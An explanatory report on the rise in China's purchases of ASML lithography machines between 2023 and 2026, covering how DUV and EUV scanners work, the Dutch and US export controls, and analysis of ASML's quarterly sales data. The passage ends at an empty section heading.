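# The surge in China's purchases of ASML lithography machines, 2023–2024

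## DUV machines, ASML's sales figures and the export controls

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, then stayed between 39% and 49% until late 2024. The Netherlands and the United States tightened their export controls on the machines in 2023 and 2024, and observers disagree about how much of the buying the controls prompted.

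### How the machines differ

The lithography machine in a modern chip factory, or fab, is a scanner. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors then shrink the image and project it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The scanner exposes one small field at a time, sweeping the mask and wafer past the light together, until it has covered the whole wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material, and the wafer returns to be exposed for the next layer. A chip needs dozens of layers, and in chips with the finest features each layer must align with the one beneath to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

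How fine a pattern a scanner can print depends on its light and its optics. The Dutch export rules use a standard formula for this, which Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), a rule in the Dutch government gazette, spells out:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Resolution here means half the distance between the centers of neighboring lines, and numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. A shorter wavelength or a larger numerical aperture gives finer lines.

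Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 248 or 193 nm. "Dry" DUV machines have air between the lens and the wafer, which limits the numerical aperture to at most 1. The best dry machines reach about 0.93, which at 193 nm gives a resolution of about 52 nm. Immersion DUV machines use the same 193 nm light but keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and improves the resolution to about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and resolve about 10 nm, even with an aperture of only 0.33. The Dutch controls cover DUV scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or finer, so they apply to immersion machines but not dry ones.

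Chipmakers name each generation of their process, or "node", with a length, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. These lengths once described a real dimension but are now mostly labels. Dry machines can print the finest layers of chips down to roughly the 65 nm node, including many power, sensor and car chips. They also print the coarser layers of newer chips. Immersion machines can print the finest layers down to 28 nm without much difficulty. The leading manufacturers use EUV for the finest layers at 5 nm and below, and some started using it at 7 nm.

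A fab without EUV can still go past 28 nm by multi-patterning, which means printing one fine layer in several passes. The finest metal lines on a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm, but an immersion scanner with a resolution of 36 nm can print at best one line every 72 nm in a single exposure. The fab therefore splits the pattern between two or more masks and prints each new set of lines in the gaps left by the last. (A variant prints once and doubles the lines by depositing material along their edges.) Every additional exposure takes up scanner time, and any misalignment between passes can ruin the chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made advanced chips this way. Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected Chinese firms to reach 7, 5 and eventually 3 nm with DUV machines,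 but with ever-worse yields, meaning a shrinking fraction of chips that work. He considered the result economically unviable. ASML sells these machines and had an interest in that conclusion, though the point about yields is ordinary engineering.

Multi-patterning is also why the export rules cover alignment as well as resolution. The immersion models discussed here all have the same wavelength and aperture. The rules distinguish the newer ones by "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one it printed earlier. The first of two bands, an overlay of 1.50 nm or better, covers ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors, the 2050i and 2100i, which ASML calls "critical" immersion systems. The second, an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, covers the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which ASML calls "mid-critical".

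### How to read ASML's figures

ASML reports two sales totals. Net system sales are its revenue from machines, mostly scanners, with some measuring and inspection equipment. Total net sales also include revenue from service and upgrades for machines already installed in customers' fabs. The quarterly percentages for China are shares of net system sales, but some other figures are not. In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Zhang (2026) reports a forecast from the company's third-quarter results that China will bring in about 20% of sales in 2026. That figure is a share of total net sales, so it is not directly comparable with the 46% for 2023.

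China's share of ASML's sales can also change because sales elsewhere change. If ASML sells €2 billion of machines to China and €4 billion elsewhere in one quarter, then €2 billion to each in the next, China's share rises from 33% to 50% even though sales to China stayed the same.

ASML splits its sales by region according to the "ship to location", the place where it delivers the machine, regardless of the buyer's nationality. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan all run fabs in China, and a scanner delivered to any of those fabs counts as a sale to China. China's published share of sales is therefore an upper bound on the share bought by Chinese-owned companies.

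After a customer places an order, ASML takes many months to build the machine and books the revenue only once it has shipped. For some machines it books the revenue only after acceptance tests in the customer's fab, which can push the sale into a later quarter than the shipment. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, puts the backlog of orders at €38.8 billion, against total net sales of €32.7 billion for the year. At that rate ASML would need more than a year to fill the orders it already held. Revenue in a given quarter of 2023 can therefore reflect a decision that a customer made in 2022 or earlier. Export controls, however, apply when the machine leaves the country, because that is when the exporter needs the licence.

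### The controls in order

Sales of ASML's EUV machines were restricted first, starting in 2019, according to the company's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023). The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, so the company's sales figures for China include none.

On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put some types of chipmaking equipment on its control list and required licences for supplying Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant roughly the 16/14 nm node and below. The rule also restricted US citizens and companies from supporting such fabs, even where the goods fell outside US law. A year later, the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing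 Items* (2023) added DUV scanners to the list.

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would require export licences for the most advanced immersion DUV machines. In her letter, reproduced in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she wrote that the government wanted controls on chip technology to keep Dutch goods out of military and other unwanted uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. She would have preferred an international control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of sensitive goods. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so she saw little chance of agreement and chose a national list. She did not define "most advanced" in the letter. ASML said the same day that it took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later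 models, and that less advanced immersion machines served customers at mature nodes well.

ASML had correctly interpreted the planned Dutch export controls, which were published on 30 June 2023. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) covers lithography machines with both a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that this meant the NXT:2000i and subsequent immersion systems, and that the Dutch government controlled none of the company's other shipments except EUV systems. The rule names no country. The ministry expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year afterwards for all the equipment on the list, which also includes some thin-film deposition machines.

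The rule was announced in March 2023 and took effect on 1 September, two months after publication. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said that companies would have the time they needed to adapt. Deliveries continued after September. TiPost's *ASML*, a Chinese business outlet's report of a company statement, describes a Dutch licence that let ASML keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models to China until the end of 2023 under existing contracts. Chinese customers therefore had nearly ten months, from the minister's letter in March to the end of the year, in which they knew the controls were coming and could still receive the machines.

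On 17 October 2023 the United States extended its controls to the older immersion models, with effect from 17 November. American export law normally does not cover a foreign-made machine if US parts make up only a small share of its value. The new rule cut that allowance to zero for scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, so any US part could bring them under American jurisdiction. The allowance probably remained for the more advanced machines because the Netherlands already required export licences for them.

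The American rule restricted sales by fab as well as by model. ASML said in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), issued the day the rule was announced, that it understood the rule to apply to a limited number of Chinese fabs engaged in advanced manufacturing. It expected the rule to affect the regional split of its sales in the medium to long term, but not to have a material effect on its 2023 results. After talks with US officials, it said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule restricted certain mid-critical immersion systems for "a limited number of advanced production facilities". A Chinese fab outside that group could still buy an NXT:1980i without a licence from the Dutch or US government.

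In the same statement, of 1 January 2024, ASML said the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and 2100i machines in 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China. The Dutch rule allows this if the minister sees foreign or security policy grounds, if false information was supplied, or if the licence's conditions were broken. ASML did not say which ground applied or how many machines it could no longer ship, only that it expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

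For most of 2024 ASML needed export licenses from The Hague for its newer immersion machines and from Washington for some deliveries of the older ones. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty. On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government took back control of licensing for the older machines. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) adds the overlay band from 1.50 to 2.40 nm to the Dutch control list, effective the next day. An exception in the American rule made the handover possible. ASML cited this exception in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) and said that from 7 September it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for export licenses for the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

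ASML called this a technical change. It went further than the American rule by requiring a Dutch licence for every export of these models outside the EU, whichever fab they were going to. But the Dutch government stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge applications case by case and had not banned exports. It expected nine extra applications at first and five a year after that. Those applications could still cover many machines, since a single licence can cover deliveries to several customers, as the one from 2023 did. The requirement took effect a day after it was announced, a much shorter interval than in 2023.

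Later changes have mostly extended the controls to equipment and software used with the scanners. In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more equipment to the US control list and extended US authority to more goods made abroad. The United States exempted the Netherlands and some other allies from that wider authority because, according to the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, it expected them to adopt rules of their own. The Netherlands published an extension of its controls six weeks later, which took effect on 1 April 2025. It covers certain inspection and measuring machines, software for optimising DUV masks, and any equipment that raises the output of a controlled scanner by 1% or more. An upgrade to a scanner already in China can therefore need a licence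 even if the scanner was shipped without one.

In November 2025 the band up to 1.50 nm moved from the Dutch national list to the EU's common list of dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) leaves the band from 1.50 to 2.40 nm under Dutch rules. Ma (2026) reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* that a stricter American proposal, the MATCH Act, was still a bill in late November 2026 and that the Dutch government opposes its reach beyond US borders.

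ASML could still ship the 1970i and 1980i immersion machines to most Chinese fabs without a licence for the first eight months of 2024, and after that with a Dutch one. Dry DUV scanners stayed outside these licence rules throughout. Accounts of these years often wrongly describe a Dutch ban on all immersion machines from 2024. The mistake is understandable, since ASML had warned Chinese customers not to expect the NXT:2000i and later models after the end of 2023, and news of the revoked licence came out on New Year's Day.

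| Immersion model | Licence first necessary for China | Issued by | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1970i | 17 November 2023, for certain advanced fabs only | United States | Dutch licence for all exports outside the EU from 7 September 2024 |
| NXT:1980i | 17 November 2023, for certain advanced fabs only | United States | Dutch licence for all exports outside the EU from 7 September 2024 |
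| NXT:2000i | 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | On the EU list since 15 November 2025 |
| NXT:2050i | 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | 2023 licence partly revoked around the end of that year; on the EU list since 15 November 2025 |
| NXT:2100i | 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | 2023 licence partly revoked around the end of that year; on the EU list since 15 November 2025 |

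## China's share quarter by quarter, 2023 to 2026

China's share of ASML's machine sales peaked at 49% in the first half of 2024. Its spending on the machines peaked in the third quarter, at about €2.8 billion, when its share had fallen to 47%. Because the two peaks fall in different quarters, the table lists sales to China and elsewhere in euros as well as China's share.

| Quarter | Net system sales (€m) | China's share | China (€bn) | Elsewhere (€bn) |
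|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 5,342 | 8% | 0.43 | 4.91 |
| Q2 2023 | 5,606 | 24% | 1.35 | 4.26 |
| Q3 2023 | 5,308 | 46% | 2.44 | 2.87 |
| Q4 2023 | 5,683 | 39% | 2.22 | 3.47 |
| Q1 2024 | 3,966 | 49% | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Q2 2024 | 4,761 | 49% | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Q3 2024 | 5,926 | 47% | 2.79 | 3.14 |
| Q4 2024 | 7,116 | 27% | 1.92 | 5.19 |
| Q1 and Q2 2025 | about 11,300 | about 27% | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Q3 2025 | about 5,550 | 42% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
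| Q4 2025 | about 7,600 | 36% | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 6,279 | 19% | 1.19 | 5.09 |
| Q2 2026 | 6,564 | 14% | 0.92 | 5.65 |
| Q3 2026 | 8,373 | 23% | 1.93 | 6.45 |

The euro figures for China are ASML's net system sales multiplied by China's share. ASML rounds the shares to whole percentages, so each figure can be off by €20 million to €40 million, which is too little to matter here. The quarterly figures add up to €6.4 billion for 2023, or 29% of that year's net system sales of €21.939 billion, and to €9.0 billion for 2024, or 41% of €21.769 billion. Both percentages match the annual shares in ASML's *2024 Fourth-Quarter and Full-Year results* (2025).

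The figures for 2025 are rougher. Zacks, an investment research firm, puts machines at 74.9% of that year's €32.67 billion in total net sales, or about €24.5 billion. *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*, a page on the financial data site Stock Analysis, lists €24.38 billion of machine sales for the twelve months to June 2025, and subtracting the second half of 2024 leaves €11.3 billion for the first half of 2025. China's share for that half is also calculated by subtraction, using its total for the year minus its third and fourth quarters. It agrees with the 27% that *ASML Q2 2025 presentation*, a summary on Investing.com, gives for the second quarter alone.

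For 2026, machine sales are total net sales minus service and upgrade sales. ASML's second-quarter press release (2026) has both figures for the first two quarters. *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, has them for the third.

### Chinese buying and buying elsewhere

One can measure how much China's purchases and everyone else's each contributed to a change in China's share by recalculating the share with one held constant and the other changing as it actually did.

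Nearly all of the first jump in China's share, in the second quarter of 2023, came from increased Chinese buying. China's purchases tripled from the previous quarter, from €0.43 billion to €1.35 billion, while sales elsewhere fell by about €0.65 billion. If sales elsewhere had held steady, China's share would still have reached 21% or 22%, rather than 24%.

The next one was more mixed. From the second quarter to the third, sales to China rose by about €1.1 billion and sales elsewhere fell by about €1.4 billion, so ASML's machine sales as a whole went down slightly in the quarter that made China its largest market. With sales elsewhere held at €4.26 billion, the calculation is:

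2.44 ÷ (2.44 + 4.26) = 36%

The published share was 46%, so ten of the 22 points depended on the fall in sales to other countries. If China's purchases had stayed at €1.35 billion and only the rest had fallen, the share would have been 32%. Chinese buying was the larger cause on either calculation. China's purchases rose by about 80%, but the move from 24% to 46% is not enough to show this, because the share could have risen just as far with a much smaller increase in purchases if sales to other countries had fallen further.

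China's share can be a misleading guide to how much it bought. In the first quarter of 2024, the share rose from 39% to 49%, the highest in the series, even though China's purchases fell by 12%, because sales elsewhere fell by 42%. If sales elsewhere had not changed, China's share would have dropped to 36%. Over the next two quarters, Chinese purchases grew by more than 40% to a record €2.79 billion, but the share fell slightly because sales elsewhere grew faster.

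The full-year pattern is similar. ASML sold almost exactly the same value of machines in 2024 as in 2023, but sales to China rose by about €2.6 billion while sales elsewhere fell by about €2.7 billion. Taiwan's share fell from 30% to 11%, or from roughly €6.6 billion to €2.4 billion, which is more than the whole decline outside China. The "weak demand elsewhere" was therefore mostly weak deliveries to Taiwan, while sales to the United States rose by about €1.5 billion.

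### The drop at the end of 2024

In the fourth quarter of 2024, China's share fell from 47% to 27%. Chinese purchases fell by about €0.9 billion, or 31%, to a level close to that of the first quarter, while sales elsewhere rose by about €2.1 billion. The fall in Chinese purchases alone would have reduced the share to 38%, and the growth elsewhere alone would have reduced it to 35%, so growth elsewhere was the somewhat larger cause.

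Judging by ASML's regional shares, the growth appears to have come from South Korea, where machine sales doubled to about €1.8 billion; the United States, where they rose by about €0.75 billion; and Japan, where they rose from about €0.1 billion to €0.7 billion. Sales of EUV machines, none of which could go to China, were about €0.9 billion higher than in the previous quarter.

This last point affects every figure in the table. A quarter with many EUV deliveries lowers China's share even if Chinese fabs buy exactly as many DUV machines as before. Leaving EUV out gives a better idea of China's weight among the buyers of everything else, which is nearly all DUV with some inspection equipment:

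- In 2023 ASML sold about €12.7 billion of machines other than EUV, and China took about half.
- In 2024 it sold about €13.5 billion, and China took two thirds.
- In 2025 it sold about €12.7 billion, and China took a little over 63%.

The 2025 figure uses the 48% of machine sales that Zacks attributes to EUV. China's share of non-EUV sales hardly fell in 2025, although its published share of all machine sales dropped from 41% to 33%. Its purchases fell by about €0.9 billion, while EUV sales grew by more than €3 billion. Some non-EUV machines also needed licences, so China's share of the machines ASML could freely sell there was probably higher than these figures.

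### The forecast for 2025

In October 2024 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, forecast that China would account for around 20% of the company's revenue in 2025. ASML (2024) expected total net sales of €30 billion to €35 billion that year, so the forecast implied about €6 billion to €7 billion from China, including service.

The forecast for China's share was well below the actual figure. Total net sales were €32.67 billion, within the forecast range, but China bought about €8.1 billion of machines, which is 25% of total net sales before counting service or upgrades. With those included, China's share was probably nearer 29%.

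The forecast had looked more accurate in the first half of the year, when China's share of machine sales stayed around 27% and its purchases averaged €1.5 billion a quarter, well below the level of 2024. The share then rose to 42% in the third quarter, according to *ASML Q3 2025 slides*, another Investing.com summary. China's purchases grew by roughly €0.8 billion, and sales elsewhere fell by a similar amount, since total machine sales barely changed. In the fourth quarter, China's purchases rose again to about €2.7 billion, close to the record set a year earlier. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts China's share for that quarter at 36%, lower than in the third quarter only because sales elsewhere had risen by half.

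The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Dassen told investors in October 2025 that China had been in "a very high cycle" and that he expected "more reasonable business" the next year. Fouquet expected total net sales in China to "decline significantly" from 2024 and 2025, according to a statement quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). ASML had predicted a return to normal a year too early, which is a reason to treat its later forecasts with some caution.

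### The fall and rebound in 2026

This time China's share of machine sales fell in a single quarter, from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) by Takshashila, an Indian policy institute. China's purchases fell by more than half, to about €1.2 billion, while sales elsewhere rose by only a few percent. If sales elsewhere had stayed flat, China's share would still have fallen to about 20%. Lower Chinese buying therefore caused almost all of the decline, whereas the decline at the end of 2024 came mostly from growth elsewhere.

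China's share was even lower in the second quarter, at 14%. Its purchases came to about €0.9 billion, the lowest amount since the first quarter of 2023. *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that purchases then rose 109.5% in the third quarter.

*每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts China's third-quarter share at 23%, or about €2.7 billion. That amount is 23% of total net sales of €11.66 billion. But ASML's regional split covers machine sales, and 23% of those is €1.9 billion. The smaller figure also fits the reported doubling, since it is 2.1 times the second quarter's €0.92 billion.

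Even with the rebound, China bought about €4.0 billion of machines in the first nine months of 2026, down from €5.3 billion in the same period of 2025 and €7.1 billion in 2024. It bought €4.2 billion in those months of 2023, which included the very low first quarter.

### Did China's purchases fall, or only its share?

All year, ASML has expected China to provide about 20% of its total net sales in 2026. Because the company has raised its forecast for total sales, the amount it expects from China has grown by more than €1 billion. In January ASML (2026) expected total net sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, which would put China's share at €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion. By October the company expected €44 billion to €45 billion, as Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported, which would put China's share at €8.8 billion to €9.0 billion.

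Dassen made the same point in ASML's video interview on its second-quarter results (2026). He said the extra Chinese demand was mainly for logic chips and mainly served the domestic market. According to Zhang, Fouquet expects the construction of new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

The forecast can be compared with earlier years only by using figures that include service and upgrades. On that basis, Stock Analysis lists total sales to China of €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36% of total net sales. Caixin Global (2026) compares this 36% with 29% for 2023, but the 29% is a share of machine sales only, so the comparison understates the rise.

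China's total spending with ASML in 2023 is an estimate. In 2024 its total of €10.2 billion exceeded its machine purchases by about €1.2 billion, so China paid for roughly 19% of ASML's service and upgrades. The same share in 2023 would add about €1.1 billion to machine purchases of €6.4 billion, for a total of €7.5 billion. The real figure was probably somewhat lower, because Chinese fabs had fewer machines then.

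On these numbers, China's spending in 2026 would be about 13% below 2024 and about a fifth above 2023, while its share of total net sales would fall from 36% in 2024 to 20%. Most of the fall in share would come from growth in sales to the rest of the world, which would nearly double from €18 billion in 2024 to around €36 billion. If those sales stayed at €18 billion, China's expected spending in 2026 would still be 33% of the total. In July Fouquet expected ASML's revenue from memory chipmakers to grow by 75% in 2026 and its EUV business by about 45%.

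China's spending on machines probably fell further than its total spending. ASML's service and upgrade revenue is on course for about €12.2 billion in 2026, up from €6.5 billion in 2024. The 2026 figure includes the €3.7 billion that 虎嗅网 reports is expected for the fourth quarter. If China again pays for 19% of this revenue, that is €2.3 billion, leaving €6.5 billion to €6.7 billion of the forecast total for machines, about a quarter less than in 2024 and slightly more than in 2023. The 19% assumption is weak because controls on upgrades could have reduced China's share of service and upgrade revenue, which would leave more for machines.

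The forecast also depends heavily on the fourth quarter. To reach €6.5 billion for the year, China would have to buy about €2.5 billion of machines in that quarter, more than in any quarter of 2023. Because the forecast is only "about 20%", the total could be somewhat lower. Each percentage point is worth roughly €450 million, so a 19% share would require fourth-quarter purchases of around €2 billion.

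## Why Chinese purchases rose

The rise in Chinese purchases has four main explanations. One is pre-buying, in which fabs buy earlier or more than they need because they expect a ban. The others are that ASML was delivering old orders late, that delays by other customers freed machines for China, and that China was building many fabs for mature chips. All four can apply to the same machine. A company that feared a ban could have ordered a scanner in 2022 for a fab it was building, then received it in 2023 because a customer in Taiwan had postponed delivery of its own. ASML does not publish sales for each Chinese customer, so the best evidence is order dates, machine types and buyers' statements.

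### Old orders and other customers' delays

On a call with investors on 18 October 2023, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that most of the machines shipped to Chinese customers that year had been ordered in 2022 (ASML, 2023). Demand for ASML's machines had far exceeded supply, he said, and over two years Chinese customers had received "significantly less than 50%" of what they ordered. They had paid largely in advance for most of the machines still outstanding. In an interview released with the results, Dassen said some of the orders were from 2021 (ASML, 2023).

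The customers who delayed were mostly makers of leading-edge chips, whose smartphone and PC markets were weak. Wennink said that makers of mature chips for cars and industry were doing fairly well. Because leading-edge fabs also use simpler DUV machines, their delays freed some machines for Chinese fabs that make mature chips. ASML was also selling more DUV machines overall and expected DUV revenue to grow by about 55% in 2023, so China was getting some of the extra output as well as machines that other customers had delayed.

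Chinese customs figures fit this account for 2023. *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* (Hsiao, 2024) lists 93 Dutch lithography machines in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023. If Wennink's two years were 2021 and 2022, the 171 machines delivered in those years were less than half of what Chinese fabs had ordered. ASML would then have had more than 171 machines left to deliver at the start of 2023, about as many as it delivered that year.

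Old orders explain much less of China's purchases in 2024. On the October call, Wennink put China's share of the backlog at about 20%, or €7 billion of a total just over €35 billion. China took €2.2 billion of machines in the last quarter of 2023, which would leave €4.8 billion of those orders for later. It bought €9.0 billion of machines in 2024, so on these figures nearly half of that year's purchases came from orders placed after September 2023. The 20% was rough, but even if the true share was 25%, new orders made up more than a quarter of the 2024 total.

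Chinese customers were probably still ordering in the summer of 2023. An analyst asked whether China's share of the backlog had fallen now that ASML was shipping so much there, and Wennink answered that it had stayed about the same. Without new Chinese orders, the third quarter's deliveries alone would have cut the share from 20% to about 15%. This evidence is weaker because Wennink was speaking in round numbers, and an error of a few points would account for most of that gap.

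Wennink said deliveries from the backlog had made 2023 a great year for DUV in China, and that he did not expect the same volume in 2024. The new American rule would also stop immersion sales to "a handful" of Chinese fabs. Instead, China's purchases rose by about 40%. His forecast made sense if ASML was clearing a backlog, so the increase suggests that something else was driving sales by 2024.

### The machines about to be banned

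On the same call, an analyst asked what percentage of the year's shipments to China would fall under the restrictions due on 1 January 2024. Wennink said the part "now excluded" was between 10% and 15%. That share of China's €6.4 billion of machine purchases in 2023 is roughly €0.6 billion to €1.0 billion. He did not specify whether he meant the number of machines or their value. If he meant the number, the amount in euros was probably higher, since the controlled models were among the more expensive ones.

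This figure puts an upper limit on one kind of pre-buying, a rush for machines that ASML would soon be unable to ship. Even if ASML delivered all €1.0 billion of these machines in the second half of 2023, and China would have bought none of them without the controls, China's other purchases in that half were still €3.7 billion, about twice its purchases in the first half. Some of these machines were probably ordinary purchases, so the rush could have been smaller than €0.6 billion.

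Wennink's 10–15% excludes machines bought early for fear of later rules. At least 85% of the shipments were still legal, but a buyer could reasonably doubt that such sales would stay legal. Over seven months in 2023, the controls spread from the newest immersion models to some sales of the NXT:1980i, so a company planning a fab for 2025 had a reason to take its 1980i machines early.

Order dates in 2022 do not rule out pre-buying either. TrendForce's *Surge in Chip Manufacturing Equipment Imports from the Netherlands to China* (2023) gives ASML's lead time as about 18 months, which would mean that machines delivered in late 2023 were ordered in the second or third quarter of 2022, before the American controls of that October. But Wennink gave 18 months as the lead time for EUV machines and only "more than 12 months" for the company's machines in general. If the lead time was nearer 12 months,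 some of those orders would have come after the October rules.

Chinese chipmakers had reasons to worry even before then. They had been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and in December 2020 Washington had put SMIC on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. This worry could partly explain the low fill rate, because customers who expect rationing or a ban may order more machines than they need, and the supplier then fills a smaller fraction of their orders. Lin (2022) reports that SMIC told investors in November 2022 that its equipment purchases had kept pace with its expansion. That is hard to reconcile with a serious shortage of scanners at SMIC, although other Chinese customers may have been worse off.

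### Imports at the end of 2023

Much of the evidence for stockpiling came from monthly customs data. China imported 21 Dutch lithography machines for $672.5 million in October 2023 and 16 for $762.7 million in November, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's imports of Dutch chip-making equipment surged tenfold in November*. The Taipei Times put December's imports at $1.1 billion, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, and attributed them to firms rushing to buy before the Dutch restrictions. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), had already called the autumn's imports a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

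The percentages are large partly because the starting point was tiny. November's increase of 1,050% implies imports of about $66 million in November 2022, enough for only a few machines. Spending also rose each month within the quarter, which is better evidence that buyers were rushing to order before ASML's permission to ship its newest immersion models to China was due to expire at the end of the year. The average price rose from about $32 million per machine in October to $48 million in November, which suggests a larger share of advanced models. December's spending would have been higher if ASML had not cancelled some shipments at the US government's request.

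Lead times were more than a year, so few of these machines can have been ordered in response to the Dutch announcement in March. The deadline could still have affected when existing orders arrived, since ASML and its customers both had reason to prioritize the controlled models. Hsiao found a similar pattern in Chinese imports of Japanese chipmaking equipment, which grew fastest in July and December 2023. Japan's own controls took effect on 23 July.

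### What is known about the buyers

SMIC gave the most direct evidence of early buying. In November 2023 it raised its planned capital spending for the year to about $7.5 billion. According to the South China Morning Post, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors the company would let suppliers deliver tools earlier because geopolitics was complicating shipment times. Zhao wanted to make sure production could start at the fabs SMIC had already begun building. According to DIGITIMES (2023), there were four such fabs, and equipment accounted for about 75% of the year's spending, or $5.6 billion.

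SMIC had idle capacity at the time. In the third quarter its capacity grew by almost 6% while its utilisation, the share of that capacity in use, slipped to 77.1%, according to FINET (2023). That was 15 percentage points lower than a year before. Zhao said the market had not rebounded as people had hoped at the start of the year. A chipmaker can sensibly expand during a slump, because a fab takes years to build and fill. But SMIC was taking equipment earlier than it had planned, despite its idle capacity, and it gave geopolitics as the reason, so this counts as pre-buying even though the equipment was for real fabs.

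SMIC had also raised its spending plan a year earlier, from $5 billion to $6.6 billion, according to TelecomLead's *SMIC lifts Capex to $6.6 bn from $5 bn*, published after the American controls of October 2022. Neither increase shows how much went to ASML. By Hsiao's figures, lithography made up about a quarter of the chipmaking equipment China imported in 2023. If SMIC divided its spending the same way, it spent about $1.5 billion on lithography, roughly a fifth of ASML's machine sales to China. That would mean most of the surge came from other buyers.

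A US congressional committee later obtained sales data from ASML and four other large toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, it names five Chinese companies that were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024:

- SMIC's Beijing company
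- YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash memory, the kind used for storage
- SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, three smaller chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei

CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of DRAM (working memory), bought from four of the five companies, and its affiliate CXJD bought from all five. ASML therefore sold to YMTC and CXJD, but the committee does not give the amounts or dates. Hua Hong, another large Chinese contract chipmaker, is a plausible buyer because it makes mature chips, but this is an inference.

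Some of these customers had particular reason to fear being cut off. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment and services (€2.6 billion at the committee's exchange rate) to companies that were already on one of three US restriction lists. That was about a quarter of ASML's revenue from China that year. The figure excludes almost all sales to SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the US did not list until December 2024. In most cases these lists do not bind a Dutch exporter, so the companies could still buy from ASML. The committee favours much tighter controls and consistently describes Chinese purchases as stockpiling, but its sales figures come from the toolmakers.

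### Immersion and dry machines

The committee's data also show that China's share of ASML's sales rose more for immersion scanners, which were under threat of controls, than for dry machines, which were not. By number of machines, China took 26% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of the dry machines, which never needed a licence under the lithography rules, rose from 36% to 52% and then 64%.

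In 2023 China's share of immersion machines rose by 19 percentage points and its share of dry machines by 16. Fear of the lithography controls should have affected immersion purchases much more, so the main cause that year was probably something that affected both, such as the old orders, the delays elsewhere or the new fabs. In 2024 the immersion share rose by 25 points and the dry share by 12. A growing fear of controls would produce that gap, but so would a slump among leading-edge customers elsewhere, who buy many immersion machines, or a shift in Chinese construction towards 28 nm fabs.

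Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of the export controls. Some of the extra 1980i machines must have replaced the newer models. But replacement cannot explain the whole increase, because purchases of all the excluded machines came to at most about €1.0 billion in 2023, and China's total purchases grew by €2.6 billion in 2024. The 1980i can be used for both 28 nm and 7 nm production, so the orders don't show how the buyers planned to use it.

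### Purchases of other equipment

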